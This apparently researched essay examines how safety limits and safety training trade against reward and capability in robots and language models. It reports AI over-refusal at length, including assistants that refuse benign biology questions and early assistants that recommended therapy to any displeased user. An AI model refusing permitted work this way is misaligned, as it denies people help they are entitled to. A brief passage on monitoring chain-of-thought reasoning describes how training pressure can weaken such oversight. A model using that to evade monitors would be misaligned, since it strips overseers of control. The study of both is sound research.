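Suppose a delivery robot chooses a speed *v* between 0 and 10. Its reward is 20*v* − *v*², its harm is 5*v*, and the limit is 25. For a given λ, the best speed is 10 − 2.5λ. If the robot finds that speed in every round and η is 0.04, training goes as follows:

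| Round | λ | Speed | Reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.5 | 93.8 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.25 | 85.9 | 31.3 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 5.63 | 80.9 | 28.1 |
| Eventually | 2 | 5 | 75 | 25 |

The limit reduces the robot's reward by a quarter. With a limit of 60, λ would stay at zero and the robot would keep its full speed.

If the step size η is 0.16, λ jumps from 0 to 4 and back forever, and the robot alternates between full speed and standing still. In real training, the policy also changes gradually, which causes a further problem. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes how agents behave unsafely while the weight is still small and become too cautious once it has grown large. The paper's remedy is an extra penalty whenever the agent is over the limit. This penalty grows with the excess, but it is weaker where a small change in the policy has a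 large effect on harm, so that the agent does not overshoot.

The final λ is the limit's shadow price, the reward lost for each unit the limit is tightened. Suppose training ends with a policy that meets the limit exactly and has the highest possible *R* − λ*H*. A policy with one more unit of harm can then earn at most λ more reward, since otherwise its *R* − λ*H* would be higher. For the same reason, a policy with one less unit of harm must earn at least λ less. In the example, λ is 2. Raising the limit from 25 to 26 increases the robot's reward by 1.96, and lowering it from 25 to 24 reduces the reward by 2.04.

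Tightening a limit should therefore lower the reward at least as much as loosening it by the same amount would raise the reward. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) observed this in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots, when they trained agents under limits of 15, 25 and 35. Going from 25 to 15 lowered the reward by much more than going from 25 to 35 raised it.

### Weighted sums and the options they miss

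A simpler method is to fix the weight in advance and have the agent maximise *R* − *wH*. For the delivery robot, a weight of 2 gives the same speed as a harm limit of 25. But the designer would have to know the right weight, which changes with the task. If deliveries become twice as valuable, the robot with a fixed weight of 2 speeds up to 7.5 and its harm rises to 37.5. The Lagrangian method would raise λ to 4 and keep the harm at 25.

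Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for writing safety requirements as limits rather than fixed penalties. If a fixed penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. They add that safety usually has a point beyond which less harm makes no practical difference, which a limit can express but a fixed penalty can't. Tests by Tomilin and colleagues support their argument. With a fixed penalty, agents kept within a limit of 25 on seven of the eight easiest tasks but only two of the eight hardest. With the Lagrangian method, they kept within it on seven of the easiest and all of the hardest, though often with a low reward.

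Weighted sums also miss some options altogether. Take the four versions of an agent from the earlier example, but suppose that B completes only 75% of its tasks instead of 88%:

| Version | Tasks completed | Incidents per 10,000 tasks | Score with weight *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30 | 90 − 30*w* |
| B | 75% | 12 | 75 − 12*w* |
| C | 80% | 20 | 80 − 20*w* |
| D | 70% | 3 | 70 − 3*w* |

No version dominates another now, so all four are on the Pareto frontier. B is the best single version under a limit of 15 incidents, but no weight gives it the highest weighted sum, because B beats A only if *w* is above 0.83 and beats D only if *w* is below 0.56. A has the highest weighted sum for weights below about 0.74 and D for weights above that, so C never has the highest sum either. On a graph of success against incidents, B and C lie below the straight line from D to A, where the frontier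 curves inward.

The Lagrangian method also misses B, since at any moment it too maximises a weighted sum. With a limit of 15, λ would hover around 0.74 while the choice flipped between A and D. A developer could use this switching by sending four ninths of its tasks to A and the rest to D, which gives 15 incidents and a success rate of 79%, better than B. If such mixtures count as options, B is no longer on the frontier. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on a similar result, that the frontier has no inward curves and weights can find all of it if one allows every policy whose rule stays the same over time. Missing options like B matters when a developer must release one version, or when customers would object to a lottery that sends nearly half of them to the version with 30 incidents.

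Other formulas can select B. The Chebyshev method compares each option with an ideal one, here 90% success and 3 incidents, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If one percentage point of success counts as much as one incident, the largest shortfalls are 27 for A, 15 for B, 17 for C and 20 for D, so the method picks B. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) recommends such formulas for inward-curving regions. The formulas are awkward to use in reinforcement learning, though, because the standard algorithms depend on adding up scores step by step, and largest shortfalls can't be added up that way.

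*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested the problem in a small environment with a known frontier. Weighted sums with 11 weight settings failed to find solutions where the frontier curves inward. Pareto Q-learning, which tracks many undominated options, found most of the frontier and learned faster.

### Safety Gym in 2019

On 21 November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a common set of tasks for testing such algorithms. Ray and colleagues built it around three simulated robots: Point, which slides on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot had to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box into place. Along the way it had to avoid danger zones, vases, pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons. The layout changed at random before every run, so an agent couldn't memorise a safe route.

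Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 steps per run with an unsafe contact. The table shows results averaged over 18 combinations of robot, task and difficulty. PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms that ignore harm. CPO (constrained policy optimization) calculates the penalty from scratch at every update. Both columns are relative to PPO, and excess harm means harm above the limit.

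| Algorithm | Reward | Excess harm |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| TRPO with the Lagrangian method | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| PPO with the Lagrangian method | 0.24 | 0.03 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but lost 70% to 76% of the reward. CPO kept more of its reward but exceeded the limit in nearly all environments. Ray and colleagues attribute these violations to errors in CPO's approximations.

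The losses varied widely. The Lagrangian version of TRPO lost 55% of ordinary TRPO's reward on the easier levels and 86% on the harder levels, where obstacles were denser. With Doggo, the Lagrangian agents earned about 0% and 5% of PPO's reward. Doggo had learned to run with ordinary PPO and TRPO, so it could do the tasks. The constrained agents mostly failed to learn to walk safely at all, so their low rewards may reflect a training failure more than the reward lost by avoiding obstacles. Ray and colleagues also caution that they tuned the algorithms by hand and that better settings could improve the results.

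### Results in 2025 and 2026

Later algorithms did much better, mostly in tests on Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor to Safety Gym. *SGPC* (2026) still used it as late as November, testing agents at harm limits of 25, 15 and 5. Belouadah and colleagues compared their new algorithm with eleven others on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks at a limit of 25, and theirs stayed under the limit on all nine. In one task, a Point robot had to reach goals among danger zones. Their agent earned a reward of 23.8 with a harm of 23.7, while another variant of the Lagrangian method earned 6.4 with a harm of 25.1. CPO still exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks. But on a running task with a speed limit, an older algorithm, FOCOPS, earned 43% more than the new algorithm and stayed within the harm limit.

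Belouadah and colleagues compare constrained algorithms only with one another, so their scores don't show how much the limit itself reduces reward. Tomilin and colleagues trained an unconstrained agent, PPO, and seven algorithms that take harm into account. They used eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The table covers the easiest level, and its last column gives the highest reward that any of the seven reached with harm below 25.

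| Task | PPO's reward (harm) | Best reward within the limit (harm) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding robot reaches goals | 36.6 (100) | 34.3 (25) | −6% |
| Sliding robot pushes a block | 64.5 (228) | 64.3 (24) | 0% |
| Sliding robot circles a point | 127 (45) | 115 (25) | −10% |
| Robot arm reaches a target | 206 (85) | 177 (6) | −14% |
| Six-legged robot keeps two feet off the ground | 16.8 (60) | 16.6 (12) | −1% |
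| Humanoid keeps to a speed limit | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12) | −55% |
| Humanoid moves under a low ceiling | 5,230 (20) | 4,848 (17) | −7% |
| Walking robot avoids marked zones | 8,262 (15) | 9,137 (16) | +11% |

These losses are far smaller than in 2019, although the tasks differ and each row shows the best of seven algorithms, chosen after the results were known. The speed limit causes the largest loss because a humanoid earns reward by moving forward quickly. On several tasks, the differences are also within the range of uncertainty. Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent ten times and still had an uncertainty of about 30% on the block-pushing, six-legged and walking tasks.

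In the last two rows, plain PPO stays below the limit of 25 without being trained to, so the much lower rewards of some other algorithms are due to the algorithms and not to the limit. PPO with the Lagrangian method earned 47% less than plain PPO on the low-ceiling task, and FOCOPS earned only 877 on the walking task, about a tenth of PPO's reward.

Ordinary tuning made an even larger difference. On the block-pushing task, PPO with the Lagrangian method earned a reward of 25 with its default settings. Tomilin and colleagues then lowered the clip parameter, which restricts how much the policy can change in one update and has nothing to do with safety, from 0.3 to 0.1. The reward rose to 81 and the harm stayed at about 25. Comparing the default agent with plain PPO, which earned 64.5, would have suggested that the safety limit reduced the reward by 61%. Plain PPO might also improve with the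 new setting, but Tomilin and colleagues did not test this.

At the middle difficulty of the goal-reaching task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 73 with a harm of 25, while PPO earned 30 with a harm of 97. PPO did worse on both measures, so it had not found the best policy even for reward alone. At the hardest level of the six-legged task, the robot has to keep four of its six feet off the ground, and every agent that met the limit earned almost no reward. It isn't clear whether a better algorithm could find a safe way to walk or whether no such way exists.

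For hazards where even one failure is too many, engineers can add a safety filter, a separate program that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. Oh and colleagues study a perfect filter, which intervenes only if an action could take the agent out of the largest set of situations in which it can stay safe forever. They prove that an agent trained with this filter can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails. In their Safety-Gymnasium experiments, filtered agents had no violations during training and matched or exceeded the performance of agents without a filter. The theorem compares the agent only with the best safe policy, so the safety limit itself may still reduce performance. A perfect filter doesn't reduce it further in the long run, but a filter that blocks too much would.

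### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, applied the Lagrangian method to a language model, building on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Normally raters give one overall judgement of which answer is better, and a second model learns to predict it. Dai and colleagues instead asked raters to mark each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, and then rank the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank higher on helpfulness and a refusal higher on harmlessness. Raters agreed with each other more often on the two separate rankings (69% and 67%) than on a single overall preference (62%).

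The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which scores harm, with positive numbers for harmful answers and negative numbers for harmless ones. The team then trained the language model to maximise the average reward while keeping the average harm score below a limit, which was zero in the first round and −3 afterwards. The update for λ differed slightly from the one for robots. It changes the logarithm of λ, so the weight can become very small but never reaches zero.

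The team began with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and trained it in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training set. The share of harmful answers on the team's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 higher on harmlessness. By the standard formula for Elo, a rating system used in chess, judges would prefer the final model's answer about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

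Helpfulness and safety could both improve because Alpaca-7B was far from the frontier. Its makers had trained it to imitate 52,000 examples of followed instructions but had not trained it on people's preferences. Three rounds of training towards a helpfulness score would probably have made such a model more helpful with or without a safety limit. The two goals also do not conflict on most prompts. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a related dataset and an early version of the experiment, found no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness score and whether raters had marked it as safe. By the third round, the model was safe enough that training could concentrate on helpfulness.

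So Alpaca-7B was a dominated option on helpfulness and harmlessness alone, though it was cheaper to develop, and Dai and colleagues call the financial cost of their method substantial. To find how much the limit reduced helpfulness, one would have to compare the final model with one that had the same three rounds of training and no limit. The closest comparison in the paper is a set of runs that replaced λ with a fixed weight on harm. With low weights (0.01 and 0.5) and high weights (5, 10 and 100), the model improved on one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but still worse than those of the Lagrangian method. A trade-off thus reappeared among the trained models, even though they had all started from the same poor chatbot.

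*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) shows the two ends of that trade-off more clearly. A model trained only for helpfulness scored highest on helpfulness but poorly on harmlessness. A model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts, so it scored best on harmlessness and worst on helpfulness. A method that balanced the two goals scored quite high on both. Most of the gain in safety required only a modest loss of helpfulness, but the last part required a very large one.

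The limit in Safe RLHF also applies only to an average, and it restricts the cost model's scores rather than real harm. In the second and third rounds, the cost model was wrong about whether an answer was safe in about 15% of cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and replaces the limit on the average with one that must hold with high probability.

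### Frontiers for language models

Safe RLHF produces one model for each limit. A developer that wants to see the whole trade-off can train a series of models with different weights and plot their scores. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) compares models trained with harmlessness weights of 0.5 and 0.8. Asked for a sexually explicit scene, both declined, but the model with the lower weight offered to write a romantic one instead. On a harmless question about a personal relationship, both gave essentially the same advice, though the model with the higher weight was more cautious in tone. These are single examples, but they suggest that extra weight on harmlessness mainly reduces helpfulness on borderline prompts.

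Training a separate model for every balance of helpfulness and harmlessness takes a lot of compute. One shortcut is to train one model for each goal, from the same starting point, and take a weighted average of their parameters. If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpful model and 0.6 in the harmless one, a blend with three quarters of the helpful model sets it to 0.3. Two training runs can therefore produce a range of models with almost no extra compute. However, a blend can be worse than a model trained directly for the same balance, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while it writes its answer, as in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

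A curve that connects such models shows the best combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness that the tested methods achieved, but the true frontier may lie well beyond it. Ruling out better combinations would take a mathematical argument, not just data. Mattsson and colleagues gave such an argument about public advice, but no comparable proof exists for these trained models. Researchers can also underestimate how much safety limits reduce helpfulness if they put less effort into the unconstrained model than into the constrained ones.

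Some algorithms do have convergence guarantees. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) prove that their method converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small change to the model's parameters would improve one objective without worsening another. This guarantee is local, so a model with very different parameters, or one trained on different data, could still be better on every objective. They tested the method on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters.

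*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) tries to get past the measured curve by changing the training data. It argues that selecting data, merging parameters and rebalancing objectives during training only move a model along a fixed frontier. Its method looks for training prompts that exercise just one goal, such as helpfulness, and rewrites them so that a good answer must also be harmless and truthful. When the researchers trained a model on all the goals at once, its average reward rose by 4.6%. When they trained on one goal after another, the gains on single goals ranged from 5% to 12.4% and were especially large for harmlessness.

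## Safety training of language models and its effect on ability

Developers do most of a language model's safety training after the model has learned to predict text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, and most later methods are variations on it. Contractors first write good answers to prompts, and the model learns to imitate those answers. Contractors also rank answers, and developers use the rankings to train a reward model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, described earlier, then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. An AI can replace some of the human judges. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), an AI judged which answers were harmless, while people still judged which were helpful.

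Each of these steps changes parameters that the model's other skills also depend on. An update that makes refusals more likely may also make correct translations less likely, and if the new training data contain no translations, further training on them won't correct the problem. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* treats safety training as one more task in a sequence and proposes a method, explained in the next section, for removing the part of each update that would damage earlier skills.

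### The first measurements

Anthropic's first measurements of how safety affects ability mostly used a prompt instead of new training. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote 14 conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate, and put all 4,600 words in front of each test question. Their models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. On two tests of writing Python code, the small models did worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On a test of predicting a missing word, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, but changing how the questions were formatted affected scores much more.

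None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, so the experiment mostly measured how much making a model polite reduces its ability. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might reduce ability more.

InstructGPT was a stronger intervention. Contractors preferred the finished 175-billion-parameter model's answers to those of GPT-3 in 85% of cases. But the basic version of the training made the model worse at several public tests. The table gives scores for models of this size when the prompt included worked examples.

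| Test | GPT-3 | After training on feedback | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation from French | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the scores after Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model on some of GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning. This extra training recovered most of the loss without making contractors like the answers less. It recovered less of the loss when the prompt contained no worked examples. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the basic version 13.1 and the version with extra training 15.2.

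The researchers also tried a simpler remedy on a smaller model, which was to increase the penalty for departing from the original model's answers. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty did not restore the lost scores, and it made the model worse at doing what the contractors wanted.

Mixing in the old text doubled the training time. That sounds expensive, but the whole run still took only about 1.6% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. OpenAI had exchanged a loss of ability, which every user would have noticed, for a small extra expense during development. (Leike's estimate of 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost, mentioned earlier, includes staff time and payments for feedback.)

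In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found that this training greatly reduced the abilities of small models but not of large ones. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. Others tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. The team used both sets of judgements to train models of seven sizes, and compared each with a version that had not had this training on seven tests of language, knowledge and reasoning. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and stayed about the same when it did.

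Bai and colleagues answered "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether such training reduces the ability of large models. They got this result without mixing in pretraining text, and they suggest that large models forget less when they learn something new. Small models did lose ability, which may also be partly because the reward models were trained on few answers like those a small model writes. Nearly all the answers that crowdworkers judged came from the largest model.

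Models already specialised in Python followed the same pattern, with the large ones writing better code after training on conversations that contained almost no code. The gain was modest, and giving the original coding model a few examples in its prompt worked slightly better. So the training probably made existing skills easier to use rather than adding new ones.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

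These results are good evidence that tuning as a whole makes a large model more useful. People sometimes also cite them as evidence that the harmlessness part of the tuning does not make the model less useful. Testing that claim would require a comparison with a model that had the same helpfulness training but no harmlessness training. Safe RLHF also lacked this comparison.

InstructGPT cannot show whether training a model to be harmless reduces its ability, because, as Bai and colleagues point out, its training did not include harmlessness. Its toxicity scores support this point. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for polite and respectful text (0.20 versus 0.23), but more toxic when the prompt asked for the most biased and offensive language possible (0.40 versus 0.29), because it had become better at following instructions, including bad ones.

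Bai and colleagues trained for harmlessness and found that it conflicted with helpfulness. A reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which answers people found harmless, and one trained only on judgements of harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting which answers they found helpful. One would expect this if many of the harmless answers were refusals. In an early version of the project, many of the trained assistants gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

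Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. Saying "I can't answer that" gets a high harmlessness score and is easy to learn. Because crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful of two answers, the model could learn from the data what to avoid, but not how best to reply to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem. The team would have liked a model that explains what is wrong with a request and tries to talk the person out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator".

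The conflict was milder in larger models. When the team made harmlessness ten times as important in training a reward model, its accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% at 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% at 52 billion. These figures are for the reward model, not the finished assistant.

Bai and colleagues also trained an assistant only for helpfulness, which is the right baseline for judging the effect of harmlessness training. Crowdworkers preferred this assistant's answers to those of professional writers 51% of the time, and preferred the helpful and harmless assistant's answers 56% of the time. The difference is weak evidence that harmlessness training made the assistant better, because it conflicted with the team's other ratings of the same two assistants, and the team suspected that the writers had chosen unusual prompts.

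So the early work leaves it unclear how much harmlessness training reduces an assistant's usefulness. Some reduction is intended, since the assistant should be less useful to a person who wants help with a bank robbery. The dispute about efficiency depends on whether the training also damages unrelated skills or makes the assistant refuse harmless requests.

### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

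*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Georgia Institute of Technology, reported that safety training caused large damage to an unrelated skill in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The main model studied, s1.1-32B, was an ordinary chatbot that other researchers had trained to reason. Huang and colleagues then trained it on 1,000 safety examples, five times each.

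The researchers compared two kinds of training example. In DirectRefusal, a set they built themselves, each harmful question comes with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal. In SafeChain, an existing set, the model reasons at length before it responds. The table gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer, and the average accuracy on competition mathematics, other mathematics problems and graduate-level science.

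| Version of the model | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than the model had gained from learning to reason. Training on SafeChain halved harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Some of that 7-point loss is uncertain, because the fall from 40% to 30% on competition mathematics amounts to three problems out of 30. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues did not find this.

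Two other reasoning models built on the same chatbot also lost accuracy on the science test. Training with SafeChain lowered the accuracy of one of them, LIMO, from 49.5% to 41.4% and slightly raised its rate of harmful answers, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues write that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their experiment is too narrow to show that. They did not mix any reasoning problems into the safety training, although InstructGPT's developers had used the equivalent remedy for lost ability three years earlier. The model was also trained on the same thousand short, fixed thoughts five times over, so it may simply have learned to stop thinking. Their measure of harm is also broad enough to include a question that asks for a swear word in Spanish.

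Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) found even larger losses, and then removed much of them, in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, a follow-up that shares a researcher with the original study. They suspected that the wording of the safety examples caused the losses. Researchers usually take these examples from another model or from people, so the model being trained has to learn an unfamiliar way of writing as well as when to refuse. Consistent with this, a DeepSeek reasoning model in the original study lost only 1 point of accuracy with SafeChain, whose examples came from a related DeepSeek model.

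Xie and colleagues therefore asked the model to put each example in its own words before training on it. When the model's version was too long, or contained comments on the instructions instead of a rewrite, they kept the original example. They tested this on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters and three sets of safety data. Before safety training, the model had an average accuracy of 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers 38.3% of the time on three safety tests.

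| Safety data | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, own words | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting the examples cut the loss of accuracy from 39 points to 9 but lowered the safety score by 3 points. With R1-ACT, it more than halved the loss without lowering safety on these tests. Most of the safety tax measured with the original wording would therefore have come from poor training data. Even with the rewritten examples, the loss was still between 9 and 16 points. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples were enough to make the model refuse, which suggests that much safety training of this kind goes on longer than it needs to.

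I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

The reasoning model scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, while an ordinary chatbot of the same size scored 57.4%. Xie and colleagues allowed at most 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) for thinking and answering, so the limit may have cut off some long chains of thought.

Other recent work also tries to avoid the loss. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model generates its own safety examples from the start, and the resulting models balanced safety and reasoning well. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) uses a short warm-up on safety reasoning, selects examples of moderate difficulty, and then applies reinforcement learning with rewards that can be checked automatically. *Alignment Pretraining*, which moves part of the safety training to an earlier stage, found only a marginal effect on general ability. However, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness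 in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) noted that a slight loss remained even with methods designed to prevent it.

Finished models can be both safe and good at reasoning. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), from researchers at Huawei, compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and the three safest were all reasoning models. This is evidence against the idea that a model must reason badly to refuse reliably, though a ranking of different models can't show how much ability each one lost in becoming safe. The same study found that later training can reduce a model's safety, much as reasoning training did with the chatbot in the Georgia experiment.

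Making reasoning models easier to monitor can also take more computing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour works substantially better than checking only its actions and final answers. The reasoning tends to be more informative when it is longer. A developer can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, has similar ability and is easier to check. OpenAI calls the extra computing for each answer the monitorability tax. For example, if the smaller model uses a third as much computing per word but writes four times as many words, the tax is 33%. OpenAI also limits how it trains its models, avoiding strong direct pressure on the written reasoning because that could make it less informative. Ordinary reinforcement learning at current scales did not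 appear to make the reasoning much harder to monitor.

### From refusals to safe completions

Until 2025, OpenAI trained its models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this went wrong with o3, one of the company's reasoning models. A user asked for the exact electrical settings for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 gave all the details when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when the wording was blunter. Such requests are dual-use, meaning that the answer could help a fireworks technician or someone building a bomb.

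OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge its answer more than the user's apparent intentions. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safer alternative or a clear explanation of a refusal. Suppose the full ignition instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general advice with a pointer to professional standards scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general advice.

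Multiplying the scores rules out severe violations, since no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero. Mild violations are still possible, because an answer with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety would get 0.72 and score higher than the general advice. In such cases, more helpfulness can still make up for less safety, much as it can with the penalties in the previous section.

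At the same time, OpenAI changed the test in its policy on wrongdoing from whether the user was seeking instructions for something illicit to whether the answer would make harm materially easier. If a user asks how car thieves operate, the model can now give a broad overview.

To isolate the effect of the training, Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On dual-use prompts, the version trained to give safe completions was safer and slightly more helpful than the other. On malicious prompts, it was about equally safe and scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives instead of just refusing. However, it gave unsafe answers somewhat more often on malicious prompts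 about illicit activities.

GPT-5 scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones, though the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training. GPT-5's failures were also milder. Among unsafe answers to prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

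The helpfulness scores exclude every answer that the grader marked as unsafe, which makes the new method look more helpful by comparison. When o3 gave the fireworks technician exact settings, its answer counted as a safety failure, so it was left out of the helpfulness score. GPT-5 offers the technician a checklist without numbers, which is probably worse for an honest professional. Human reviewers' ratings include unsafe answers. The reviewers compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

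Refusal training was a dominated option, like version C in the earlier example, at least on these two measures. Yuan and colleagues did not include a model without safety training, so their results don't show how much the policy itself reduces helpfulness. Their method comes close to the "hostage negotiator" that Bai and colleagues wanted three years earlier. Research has continued in this direction. For example, *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's refusals but adds explanations and constructive suggestions.

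### Refusing harmless requests

Refusing a harmless request is a false positive, also called over-refusal. Researchers measure it by counting how many prompts a model refuses from a set that look dangerous but aren't. The older sets have become too easy. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), the recent models tested refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, a widely used set, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set designed to be harder. A developer could therefore report that over-refusal has nearly disappeared or that it affects a large share of requests, depending on the test.

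Both sets consist of prompts chosen for being difficult, so neither figure measures the share of ordinary users who meet a refusal. But difficult prompts are normal for people who work in a sensitive field. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave leading models from 2026 and some older ones the same benign, borderline and dual-use questions about biological research. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three of the models to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the benign questions, which the researchers had written to be legitimate.

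A low refusal rate is not good in itself, since a model that refuses only 0.6% of all the questions refuses few of the dual-use ones. Developers should want the rate to rise with the risk, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused benign questions slightly more often (57.9%) than borderline ones (51.9%). Safe completions had evidently not solved the problem in biology. Models answered another 15.8% of the questions only in part, and these are harder to classify because a partial answer might be a sensible safe completion or an unhelpful evasion.

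A refusal may also have a source other than the model's training. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* distinguishes refusals that the model writes from blocks by a classifier, a separate program that screens requests, and blocks by filters that check finished answers. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the classifier in front of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Almost three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the classifier, and retraining the model would not have removed it.

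## A geometric theory of when safety training costs capability

Safety training leaves some of a model's skills untouched and badly damages others. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes that the damage to each skill depends on an angle inside the model, which developers could in principle measure before training.

### Safety and capability as directions

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, around 4,000 of them in a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One can treat the list as a vector, a point in a space with that many dimensions. Earlier researchers had found that some concepts correspond to directions in this space. For example, pushing the vector along one direction makes a model more likely to refuse. Young assumes that safety and skills work in the same way, and defines

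- the safety direction *v*, an arrow of length 1 along which a model's behaviour becomes safer;
- a capability direction *c* for each skill, the arrow of length 1 along which the score for that skill rises fastest;
- the capability subspace, which contains every combination of the capability directions;
- the budget *B*, the furthest that training may move the vector. It stands for the penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its original version.

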